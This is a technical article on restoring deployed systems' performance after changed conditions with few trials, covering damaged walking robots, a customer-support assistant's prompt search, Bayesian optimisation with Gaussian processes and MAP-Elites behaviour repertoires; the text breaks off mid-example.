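# Adapting deployed AI systems to changed conditions with few trials

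## The problem: changed conditions and few trials

Adaptation with few trials is the problem of restoring a deployed system's performance after its conditions have changed, when its operators can test only a handful of alternative behaviours before choosing one. Most of the research comes from robotics. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) puts the limit at about a dozen trials and a few minutes, and calls the field "micro-data" learning, by analogy with big data. The name refers to the absolute amount of data. A method that needs a million trials is more efficient than one that needs ten million, but a robot stranded in a nuclear plant still could not use it to learn how to open a door.

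The standard example is a six-legged walking robot, or hexapod. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes one with 18 motors, a gait described by 36 numbers and a depth camera for estimating its own walking speed. Using a conventional hand-designed gait, the intact robot walked at 0.24 metres per second. With one leg missing, it walked at about 0.04 using the same gait. The control software had not changed, but a different gait would suit five legs better. Testing each possible gait requires a real walk by the damaged robot.

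A customer-support assistant has the same problem, though it is less visible. Users start asking about a product that did not exist last month, or the company rewrites its cancellation rules. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) describes an assistant that works in more than 36 languages. Product launches, withdrawn help articles and new model versions keep changing what it should answer. When LinkedIn's staff updated its instructions by hand, one round of revisions for one line of business could take weeks.

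The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. Its *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it continues any given text. Training sets the weights, and changing them takes more training. A *prompt* is the text the model receives, which includes the operator's standing instructions (such as "answer only from the help articles") followed by the user's question. An operator can rewrite those instructions in a minute without changing the weights. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, because people are too slow and expensive to read them all. The judging system at LinkedIn agreed with human labels 87% of the time on a sample of 100 support chats, so its scores are informative but wrong often enough to matter.

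### What can change

*Distribution shift* is the general term for changes to a system's inputs, environment or body after deployment. Once these change, the system's past performance no longer predicts its present performance. There are several kinds of shift, and the kind affects what can be done about it.

Sometimes only the inputs change. In the notation of *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), the probability of an input, P(X), changes while the probability of each response given that input, P(Y|X), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. An example is a support assistant whose users turn from billing questions to questions about a new product. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked for it in a million real prompts. They trained some small language models on earlier prompts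 and others on data that ran up to the test period, then had an LLM judge compare the answers. The models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on one user group or region and tested on another did far worse, losing 88% and winning 1 or 2%. The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", pools these results and is a rate of lost comparisons, not a fall in accuracy. The difference over time was smaller partly because the two models' training periods overlapped. Oddly, on the paper's main measure of similarity, prompts from different user groups were closer to each other than prompts from different months, yet the losses across groups were twice as frequent. How far the wording of prompts has drifted is evidently a poor guide to how much harm the drift does.

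In *concept drift*, the correct response changes while the question stays the same. For example, a customer might ask "How do I cancel my subscription?" just as customers did last year, but the answer that was correct then is now wrong.

Systems that act in the world face a third possibility, a shift in dynamics. Let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) defines a shift in dynamics as a change in only this probability, for at least some states and actions, while the task, the available actions and the scoring stay the same. The hexapod without its leg fits this definition because the same motor command from the same posture now leads to a different state, and the robot may fall.

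*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five parts of a system's interaction with its environment that can change: the starting state, the way the system observes the world, the hardware or numerical precision that executes its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions), the dynamics, and the reward. One event can change several of these at once. For example, a product launch brings new questions and changes the answers to old ones.

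### The problem in symbols

Call any behaviour that could go into service a *candidate*, $x$. For the hexapod a candidate is a gait; for the assistant it is a prompt or a set of weights. Let $f(x)$ be the average performance of $x$ under the new conditions, such as walking speed on five legs or the share of today's questions that the assistant resolves. Nobody knows $f$, because the old measurements describe the old conditions. The way to learn about it is a *trial*, one evaluation of one candidate, which returns

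$$y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $t$ counts the trials and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise: a foot slips, or the test questions happen to be easy ones. The *trial budget* $T$ is the number of trials the operator can afford. After $T$ trials the operator deploys one candidate, $\hat{x}$, and wants $f(\hat{x})$ to be high.

The noise can be large. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues scored prompts on 30 labelled examples. With that many examples, the score of a prompt that is right 70% of the time has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. An LLM judge can also err systematically, for instance by favouring long answers. Running more trials does not average out these errors, and the equation would need another term for them.

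Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, studies a small version of the problem in simulation. Soft robots made from a five-by-five grid of blocks lose a fifth of their actuators, which stick in the neutral position, and a search has nine trials to find a gait with better timing. The old gait is measured once on the damaged body, and this measurement does not count as one of the nine trials. The old gait is the first *incumbent*, the best candidate measured so far, which is kept as the fallback. A new gait replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher, so the final score can never fall below that of the old gait. Zhang notes that this rule determines which gait to deploy and does not make the trials themselves safe.

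The guarantee also depends on the simulator's ability to replay a gait exactly. On real hardware, scores are noisy, so the highest of several is partly luck. If ten candidates are equally good and the noise is Gaussian, the highest of their ten measurements exceeds their true score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. A slightly worse candidate can therefore easily replace the current best.

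Two measures of regret describe how well a search went. *Simple regret* is the gap in performance between the best candidate available and the one deployed, $r_T = \max_x f(x) - f(\hat{x})$. *Cumulative regret* is the sum of this gap over every candidate tried, $R_T = \sum_t [\max_x f(x) - f(x_t)]$. A robot that can stop and experiment before it resumes work needs low simple regret. Cumulative regret matters for an assistant that tries out prompts on live customers, because every bad prompt affects a customer.

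The two aims conflict. Bubeck and Munos (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved for a finite set of options that the smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on simple regret. Intuitively, a search keeps its losses down by repeating whatever looks best, which reveals little about the alternatives. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the bound as $r_T \geq e^{-C R_T}$ for some constant $C$. If a cautious search holds $R_T$ to logarithmic growth, its simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of $T$. A strategy that ignores losses along the way and discards poor options in phases can make simple regret shrink exponentially. These results describe rates, though, and with nine trials the constants may matter more.

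The gap also appears when only a few trials are allowed. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) simulated a hexapod that had up to ten trials to choose among 24 gaits, over 108 damage scenarios. Compared with keeping the default gait, the search raised the quality of the final gait by 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the whole recovery, including the trials, the gain was 0.009, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The poor gaits the robot tried during the search offset most of the benefit over that period.

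### The adaptation loop

Adaptation follows much the same cycle in both running cases, though the steps look different in practice.

| Step | Hexapod of Cully and colleagues | LinkedIn's support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Measured performance drops | A weekly schedule, a content refresh or a detected regression starts a cycle |
| Propose | Software picks a gait with high predicted speed or high uncertainty | Software blends and mutates the best prompts so far |
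| Test | The robot walks and measures its speed | The model works through a stored evaluation set; rules and LLM judges score the results |
| Update | Predictions change for that gait and for similar ones | The top prompts become parents of the next generation |
| Stop | A tested gait exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait | The search reaches a set number of generations |
| Deploy | The robot keeps that gait | The prompt passes regression checks, then goes to users in stages, with the old version ready for rollback |

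The first step, detecting the change, is easy for the hexapod because its speed collapses. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case where an agent cannot detect the change from its initial observations. The agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is now mirrored. It observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so it can detect the fault only once it moves.

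The hexapod stops searching when a gait reaches a target speed, which is a fraction of the best remaining prediction. This target drops when trials go worse than predicted. After severe damage, the search can therefore end with a slow gait, once the evidence suggests that no faster one is left.

### Retraining, diagnosis and robustness

One alternative is to retrain the system on data from the new conditions, but robots can take a long time to collect enough data. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues cite a grasping system that needed about 800,000 grasps, which 6 to 14 robot arms took two months to collect. For language models, *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), a paper on a deployed support agent for a cloud service, reports that updating a model's parameters can improve it but requires costly offline training, which is poorly suited to conditions that change fast. Wang and colleagues avoided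 retraining for the same reason. Still, retraining can produce behaviour that no stored candidate contains, and comparisons by Seegmiller and Preum suggest how much data that match the new conditions can help when a change lasts long enough to collect them.

Engineers have traditionally preferred to diagnose a fault and then switch to a contingency plan written for it. Cully and colleagues object that designers cannot foresee every fault, that the diagnosis is often wrong, and that sometimes no suitable plan exists. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, add that diagnosis gets harder as robots grow more complex, and that the extra sensors it requires add to that complexity. Diagnosis has since improved. The procedure in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) identified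 the damage correctly in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes per test. Cully's hexapod typically found a usable gait in about one minute without diagnosing the damage, although the two studies used different robots.

A repair crew can use a correct diagnosis to decide what to fix, and the diagnosis carries over to every later task. A gait that happens to work has neither advantage. When someone has foreseen the failure, a prepared plan is also hard to improve on. When a corrupted search index needed hours of rebuilding, LinkedIn's system could redirect queries to a pool of content known to be safe, which cut recovery from hours to minutes. The case against diagnosis is therefore a case against relying on a fixed list of faults. The survey reports a method that adjusts a simulator until it matches the damaged hexapod's movements, which is a kind of diagnosis, and then searches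 for a gait in that simulator. This method found good gaits in under a minute of walking and outperformed Cully's.

The remaining option is to prepare so broadly that no adaptation is necessary. Engineers vary masses, friction, lighting and other conditions in simulation and train one policy to handle them all. If this works, the policy needs no trials after the change, an advantage neither of the other approaches has. But if the real change falls outside the range covered in training, the policy has no way to improve. Coverage is also narrower than the word "robust" implies. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the interaction changed, and no method was best in every case. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no model can be robust to arbitrary concept drift, meaning changes in the relation between inputs and correct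 answers. For example, if a company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, earlier training will not reveal the change.

### Prior knowledge and surrogate models

An account of few-trial adaptation has to explain how a dozen measurements can be enough when a robot cannot test every option. Kim's robot could not try each of its 24 gaits even once, and Zhang's robots choose from a continuous range of timings. According to the 2018 survey, all successful methods combine two strategies.

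One way to learn from few trials is to use *prior knowledge*, meaning what the designers can establish before the trials begin. This may be a simulator of the intact robot, a human demonstration, or a compact way of describing movements that rules out most of the useless ones. The other way is to build a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that quickly predicts the results of trials not yet run. The search can then query the surrogate thousands of times and run real trials only on the most promising candidates. Some surrogates predict the score $f(x)$ directly, most often with a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction and assumes that similar candidates are likely to perform alike. Others predict the dynamics, and the score is then computed by simulating what each candidate would do.

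Prior knowledge and surrogate models can each fall short alone. The survey describes a hand-designed policy for getting hold of a ball that had only four adjustable parameters, about as much prior knowledge as one could hope to build in, and optimising it still took 672 trials. Cully and colleagues ran a standard surrogate-based search on the 36 raw parameters of the hexapod's gait, without their prepared store of behaviours, and it found no working controller. Zhang's benchmark provides no such store, but its search uses other prior knowledge. The search alters only the timing of a fixed kind of movement, takes its first three trials around the old gait, and uses a surrogate that treats timings as cyclic. It improved 69 of 75 simulated bodies in nine trials.

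LinkedIn's assistant departs from the pattern because it has no surrogate to predict how a new prompt will score. Business rules provide prior knowledge by guiding the first prompts and excluding forbidden ones, but the software runs each new prompt on the whole evaluation set. This is practical because the tests use stored data instead of live customers. However, a full cycle takes hours to days, and the stored data must still resemble what users ask now.

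Prior knowledge can also mislead, as the survey acknowledges, because it describes the world before the change. For damaged robots, there is still reason to trust some of it. The 2016 paper by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues assumes that behaviours that make little use of the broken part should work about as well as before, so a simulation of the intact robot remains a fair guide to them. A support assistant has no obvious counterpart to the broken part, because a new policy can invalidate answers across many topics and nothing in the old prompt shows which ones.

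## Choosing the next trial with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a form of the adaptation loop that uses a surrogate model to choose each trial. After each result, the software refits the surrogate and tests the candidate that scores highest on an *acquisition function*, which combines the candidate's predicted performance with the uncertainty of that prediction. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to work from 1964. Engineers have long used it to design systems, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to tune the training of neural networks.

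### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate, treats the unknown performances of all candidates as a single random draw from a joint normal distribution, which two functions specify. The *prior mean* $m(x)$ is the performance expected of candidate $x$ before any trials. It is often the same constant for every candidate, although simulation results can take its place. The *kernel* $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the performances of two candidates, so it determines how much a trial of one reveals about the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

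$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the prior standard deviation, the typical distance of a candidate's performance from the prior mean. The *length scale* $\ell$ sets how far apart two candidates can be for a trial of one to still help predict the other's performance.

Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, show how predictions follow from these assumptions. The results measured so far and the unknown performance at a new candidate $x$ have a joint normal distribution. Conditioning on the measured results leaves a normal distribution for the unknown one, with this mean and variance after $t$ trials:

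$$\mu_t(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ holds the measured results of the tested candidates, and $\mathbf{m}$ holds their prior means. The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between every pair of tested candidates, and $\mathbf{k}$ holds those between $x$ and each tested candidate. The measurement noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

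In the first formula, $\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}$ lists how far each trial's result was from the prior's prediction. Each difference shifts the prediction for $x$, and differences from candidates similar to $x$ generally count for more. The inverse matrix stops two nearly identical trials from counting twice. The second formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the part that the trials have removed. It does not include the measured results, so once the kernel is fixed, the remaining uncertainty depends only on which candidates have been tried.

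Suppose the prior mean speed for a damaged robot's gaits is 0.15 metres per second, the prior standard deviation $s$ is 0.05, and there is no noise. The first gait tested reaches only 0.05. For a gait one length scale away, the kernel is 61% of its maximum, so the prediction drops to 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.040. Two length scales away, the prediction is still 0.136 and the standard deviation is almost unchanged. One failed trial therefore lowers the predictions for similar gaits and barely affects the rest.

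With noise, the model's prediction for the tested gait no longer equals the measurement. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.025, the prediction is 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.022, so a second trial of the same gait would still be informative. If the operator sets the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ too low, the surrogate will overrate a gait after a lucky trial. If it is too high, the surrogate will treat real differences between gaits as noise, and the search will progress slowly.

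The length scale matters at least as much. Cully and colleagues measured its effect on the hexapod's store of about 13,000 gaits, using a Matérn kernel, which is also bell-shaped. They counted a stored gait as affected by a trial if its prediction moved by more than a quarter as much as the prediction for the tested gait. At a length scale of 0.2, a trial affected no other gait. It affected 10% of them at 0.4, the value they chose, and 80% at 0.8. In simulations with a missing leg, searches with a length scale below 0.25 rarely finished within 20 trials, because there were too many separate regions to rule out. Longer scales made the search faster but a little less thorough, with the median final walking speed falling from 0.25 metres per second at 0.1 to 0.22 at 0.8.

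The software can also estimate the length scale from the trials. Frazier describes three methods: pick the value that makes the observed results most likely, do the same with a penalty on implausible values, or average the predictions over many plausible values. With only a few results, the first method can give absurd estimates. Hvarfner (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, points out that when there are few rounds of testing, the initial trials must also reveal settings such as the length scale. Spreading the first trials evenly, as is usual, can make the length scale harder to estimate, because few trials are close enough together to show how quickly performance changes. Fixing the length scale in advance avoids this problem, but the search then depends on the designer's guess.

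### Three acquisition functions

The *upper confidence bound* adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted mean:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu_t(x) + \kappa\,\sigma_t(x)$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much the search explores. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that for many common kernels the cumulative regret of such a rule grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. The proof requires $\kappa$ to change as trials accumulate, so it does not cover a small fixed weight.

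*Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the incumbent, counting any shortfall as zero. If the incumbent scored $y^+$ and $z = (\mu_t(x) - y^+)/\sigma_t(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu_t(x) - y^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma_t(x)\,\varphi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. Some versions subtract a small offset from the predicted gain to encourage exploration.

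*Thompson sampling* draws one complete performance function at random from the Gaussian process and tests the candidate that is best under that function. It often chooses candidates with a high mean, and occasionally chooses uncertain ones whose drawn value happens to be high.

These rules can disagree about the same predictions. Suppose the incumbent scores 0.20 and the surrogate offers two candidates:

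| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance of beating 0.20 | 84% | 42% |
| Average gain when it does | 0.026 | 0.073 |
| Expected improvement | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Upper confidence bound, $\kappa = 0.05$ | 0.221 | 0.185 |

B has the higher expected improvement, even though it will probably turn out worse than the incumbent. If it does, the operator keeps the incumbent and has lost one trial. If B turns out better, the gain is likely to be several times what is possible with A. B's large standard deviation raises its expected improvement because any result worse than the incumbent counts as zero improvement.

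With a weight of 0.05, the upper confidence bound is higher for A. B's uncertainty adds only 0.005 to its score, too little to close the gap of 0.04 between the means. B would score higher than A only at a weight above 0.5. Thompson sampling would select B over A in about 35% of draws, if the two predictions are independent.

Which answer is better depends on the purpose of the trial. Expected improvement doesn't account for how badly a trial goes, so it suits a search for low simple regret. A is safer when cumulative regret matters. The choice also depends on where the predictions come from. Cully and colleagues used a low weight of 0.05 on the hexapod because they had already done most of the exploring in simulation. For a robotic arm, they found that 0.3 worked better.

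No single rule has performed best in every test. The survey by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues cites an analysis in which expected improvement could do better than the upper confidence bound on artificial test functions, and a later experiment in which the upper confidence bound did better on a physical robot learning to walk. The weight $\kappa$ is hard to set because the right value depends on the units of performance and on the kernel.

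All of these rules need some initial results, and the trials that produce them come out of the same budget. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, counted the total number of trials needed to find the best candidate, including the initial random ones. The total was high with either too few or too many random trials. They attribute this to a known weakness of rules that seek out uncertainty, which spend their early trials on the corners of the search space, where the surrogate has the fewest neighbours to learn from. With Thompson sampling, the number of initial trials made almost no difference, but the total was higher.

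### Why the number of dimensions matters

A gait with six adjustable numbers is a point in a six-dimensional space. Cully and colleagues point out that trying every combination of two values per number takes $2^6 = 64$ trials, and five values per number takes $5^6 = 15{,}625$. For the hexapod's 36 raw parameters, two values each would take about 69 billion trials.

The number of trials needed for a worst-case guarantee grows in the same way. Suppose performance cannot change by more than $C$ per unit of distance, and each parameter runs from 0 to 1. Brochu and colleagues cite a result that guaranteeing a candidate within $\epsilon$ of the best takes $(C/2\epsilon)^d$ trials in $d$ dimensions, even without noise. With $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is $5^d$, or again 15,625 trials for six dimensions. Bayesian optimisation gives up this guarantee and aims to do well on average, assuming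 that performance varies as smoothly as the kernel implies.

Even in six dimensions, seventeen trials were too few for Bayesian optimisation to beat random selection without an informative prior. In simulation, Cully and colleagues ran Bayesian optimisation over their stored gaits with a constant prior mean, so the surrogate had no information about how fast each gait had been on the intact robot. It reached a median of 0.20 metres per second, while picking stored gaits at random and keeping the best reached 0.21. The search over the 36 raw parameters had reached only 0.04. The random picks did well because every stored gait had already been through a long selection in simulation. Five of the seventeen Bayesian trials were also random, so the surrogate guided only twelve.

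Other successes on real robots have used either more trials or fewer parameters. The survey lists a four-legged robot that needed around 100 trials with 15 well-chosen parameters, a small two-legged robot that also needed about 100, and a vibrating soft robot that needed about 30. According to Frazier, the usual rule of thumb is at most 20 dimensions and up to a few hundred evaluations.

Recent work explains this limit differently. In a unit cube, the average squared distance between two random points is $d/6$, so points get farther apart as dimensions are added. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is about 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.14 in six and 0.000006 in 36, where a trial reveals almost nothing about most other candidates. Increasing the length scale in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ restores the correlation, but it also assumes a smoother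 function. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes this and takes the assumption to its limit by proposing nearly linear surrogates.

*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared leading methods on six problems with between 60 and 6,392 dimensions. It found no convincing evidence that any of the more complex surrogates beats a plain Gaussian process whose expected length scales grow with $\sqrt{d}$. The 20-dimension rule is therefore out of date as a limit on what Bayesian optimisation can handle. But most methods in the comparison had 30 initial trials and then 1,000 more, which is far more than a damaged robot can run.

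Smaller budgets favour still simpler surrogates. Many Gaussian processes have a separate length scale for each dimension to learn which parameters matter, but when there are fewer results than dimensions, the data cannot determine all the length scales. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, found that a single shared length scale often did better, even when some parameters mattered more than others. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that if length scales start out too short, the fitting procedure can get almost no information about which way to adjust them.

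With a dozen trials, finding the best possible candidate is rarely realistic. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) bounds how far a search may fall short of the optimum when its budget is too small to find it. For a damaged robot, a gait that works better than the old one may be enough.

### A nine-trial benchmark

Zhang tested whether Bayesian optimisation can do that without stored behaviours. Each simulated soft robot moves by expanding and contracting its actuators in a repeating wave. The task is to tune the actuators' *phases*, the points in the cycle at which they start, and a robot has at most 25 of them. The experimenter knows which 20% of the actuators are stuck, so the method does not have to diagnose the damage. Each body receives two damage patterns and is scored on the worse result, so that a method cannot do well through one lucky pattern.

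Zhang developed the method on 75 bodies and then generated 75 new ones with new damage. Zhang chose the new bodies based only on how they moved when intact, and fixed the list before applying any damage or running any search on them. Zhang also defined in advance what would count as success against two of the rival methods.

For each damaged robot, the search runs as follows:

1. It measures the old gait on the damaged body, outside the budget of nine trials.
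2. It spends three trials on random changes to the old gait's phases, of up to 30, 75 and 120 degrees.
3. For each of the remaining six trials, it fits a Gaussian process to all the results so far. It scores 2,048 possible gaits by expected improvement, half drawn from the whole space and half from around the incumbent, and tests the highest-scoring one.
4. It deploys the incumbent.

The kernel has one shared length scale, which is fixed in advance and grows with the square root of the number of actuators. As a result, two random gaits have a correlation of about 0.14 whether the robot has five actuators or twenty.

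The rival methods had the same nine trials and the same fallback. Random search draws gaits blindly, and Sobol search spreads them evenly. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tests small groups of gaits and centres each new group on the best of the last. CMA-ES is a similar evolutionary method that also learns which parameters should change together. The last rival follows TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches only within a limited region around the incumbent. On the sealed bodies, the Gaussian process with expected improvement had these advantages in reward, where one unit corresponds to about a metre of forward travel:

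| Rival method | Mean advantage | 95% interval | Bodies won, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.311 | 0.206 to 0.416 | 59 |
| Sobol | 0.258 | 0.147 to 0.369 | 61 |
| CEM | 0.235 | 0.098 to 0.365 | 57 |
| CMA-ES | 0.235 | 0.131 to 0.338 | 60 |
| TuRBO-style | 0.100 | −0.107 to 0.252 | 52 |

The first four advantages also appeared on the development bodies. The comparison with the TuRBO-style method is inconclusive because its interval includes zero on both sets of bodies. The original sealed plan included only the tests against random search and CEM. Zhang added the other three after seeing how the Gaussian process performed on these bodies, though the settings of the new methods were final before they ran.

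CEM and CMA-ES are also weak baselines at this budget. CEM's nine trials come in three groups of three, so it can use its results to choose new trials only twice. The timing of the gains is stronger evidence. After the three initial trials, the Gaussian process had gained 0.11 over the old gait and the TuRBO-style method 0.10. After six trials they had gained 0.36 and 0.24, while no method without a surrogate had gained more than 0.18. By the end, the Gaussian process had a mean gain of 0.51.

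Zhang could not show which parts of the design were responsible. Replacing the cyclic kernel with an ordinary one on the development bodies changed the result by 0.009, with an interval that includes zero. Swapping the initial trials with those of the TuRBO-style method also made no clear difference. The results therefore support searching with a surrogate in general more than they support this particular version.

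One likely reason Zhang's search succeeded while the hexapod's failed in 36 dimensions is that Zhang's began from a gait that still worked to some degree and drew many of its candidates from near that gait, whereas the hexapod's began from random parameters. Zhang's task was also easier, since any improvement on the damaged gait counts as a gain.

The robots' measured recovery depends on how it is summarised. Damage had lowered the reward of 62 of the 75 bodies in the pattern that counted. Across those 62, the total reward gained by adapting was 66.3% of the total lost to damage, but the median body recovered only 42.1% of its loss. Large recoveries on some bodies raise the total. One robot travelled 34.6 block widths after adapting, compared with 21.3 before it was damaged, because its original gait was not the best one available.

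Faster gaits can also strain the body more. Zhang replayed the chosen gaits and measured how far the edges of the blocks stretched or shrank. Of the 69 bodies that improved, 50 deformed more than they had with the old gait, although the average increase was only about 1%. Zhang then let a new gait replace the old one only if it caused no added deformation. This rule kept 48.7% of the mean gain, and the number of bodies that improved under both damage patterns fell from 69 to 39. The rule applied only after the search, so it did not protect the robot during the trials, nearly half of which exceeded the old gait's deformation. Preventing that would require safety constraints on the trials themselves.

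The ranking of methods did not hold in every setting. When Zhang removed 10% of each development body's blocks, the Gaussian process improved 71 of 75 bodies and gained more than twice as much as a standard TuRBO implementation. On a course with obstacles, the Gaussian process improved 63 bodies but was not the best method.

These results come from a single preprint and a two-dimensional, noise-free simulator. When Zhang replayed the chosen gaits with small random errors in timing and frequency, the mean gain fell only from 0.51 to 0.46, but the search itself used only noise-free trials. No one has tested the method on a physical robot, and Zhang plans to release the code only after peer review.

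## Preparing a repertoire of behaviours before deployment

A search with a dozen trials goes better if it starts with a small set of good candidates and an estimate of how well each one works. Cully and colleagues prepare both before deployment, using a method they named *Intelligent Trial and Error*. Software tests millions of gaits on a simulation of the intact robot and keeps the fastest of each type in a *repertoire*, or behaviour-performance map. After the robot is damaged, Bayesian optimisation searches only the repertoire, using the simulated speeds as its first predictions.

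Each of the hexapod's 36 gait parameters can take 21 values, so there are about $4 \times 10^{47}$ possible gaits. *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, from the French computing laboratory Loria, compares this to the number of water molecules on Earth. The repertoire contains about 13,000 gaits, nearly all usable on the intact robot.

### Filling the repertoire

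A program called MAP-Elites builds the repertoire. Its designers first choose a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that describes what the robot does rather than the motor commands that produce it. For the hexapod, the descriptor is the share of time that each of its six legs touches the ground. Rounding each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% produces a grid of $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Each cell represents one type of gait and can hold one example.

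MAP-Elites fills the grid as follows:

1. It generates 400 random gaits, simulates each one for five seconds, and puts each in the cell that matches its leg contacts.
2. It copies a randomly chosen gait from the grid and gives each of the copy's 36 parameters a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
3. It simulates the new gait and records its speed and leg contacts.
4. If the matching cell is empty, or contains a slower gait, the new gait goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.
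5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has simulated 40 million gaits.

This took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, but it needs to happen only once for each robot design.

An ordinary optimiser would return one fast gait for the intact robot, and that gait would probably depend on all six legs. MAP-Elites also keeps slower gaits that are the best of their type, and the robot may need one of these after losing a leg. Keeping them also helps the search. A changed copy of a gait often belongs in a different cell from the original, so a good gait of one type can lead to a good gait of another.

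Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, giving each 20 million simulations. MAP-Elites filled 83% of the cells and random sampling filled 55%. The gaits stored by MAP-Elites averaged 0.22 metres per second and the fastest reached 0.40, compared with 0.06 and 0.21 for random sampling. The researchers had expected the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground to stay empty. According to the press material, MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot lies on its back and crawls on its elbows.

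The hexapod did not need a carefully chosen descriptor. In simulation, Cully and colleagues tried ten alternatives, such as the energy each leg uses or the way the body tilts. After 17 trials on a damaged robot, the median speed with each alternative was within 17% of the speed with the original descriptor. A descriptor made of six numbers picked at random from a list of 63 gave 0.232 metres per second, against 0.241 for leg contacts. On the physical robot, using body tilt as the descriptor also gave similar results.

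The size of the repertoire also affects adaptation. Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (*Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, 2021) compared repertoires of two sizes in simulation and checked the resulting gaits on a physical hexapod. They found a trade-off between the speed of the adapted gait and the time it took to find it, and the balance depended on how difficult the damage was to overcome.

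### Correcting the simulated speeds

After damage, the simulated speeds are wrong for many gaits. The Gaussian process does not have to learn every gait's speed from scratch, though. It models only the difference between the simulated and real speeds. If $p(x)$ is the simulated speed of gait $x$, the prediction after $t$ trials is

$$\mu_t(x) = p(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{p})$$

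where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the measured speeds of the tested gaits and $\mathbf{p}$ holds their simulated speeds. This is the standard Gaussian process formula with the simulation as its prior mean. Before the first trial, every prediction equals the simulated speed. The kernel measures similarity between descriptors, so two gaits count as similar if their legs touch the ground for similar shares of the time, even if their motor parameters differ.

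The software tests the gait with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu_t(x) + 0.05\,\sigma_t(x)$. Because the repertoire is finite, it can calculate this score for every stored gait. The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted:

$$\max_i y_i \;\geq\; 0.9\,\max_x \mu_t(x)$$

If this has not happened after 20 trials, the search stops anyway and keeps the best gait found.

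Suppose a repertoire has only three gaits, A, B and C. A and B use the legs in similar ways and have a kernel value of 0.8 between them, while C has a kernel value of 0.1 with each. With the kernel used for the hexapod, a value of 0.8 could mean that one leg's ground contact differs by 22 percentage points. Each gait starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise variance is 0.001, as in the hexapod experiments. Speeds are in metres per second.

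| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated speed | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Acquisition score before any trial | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Prediction after A measures 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
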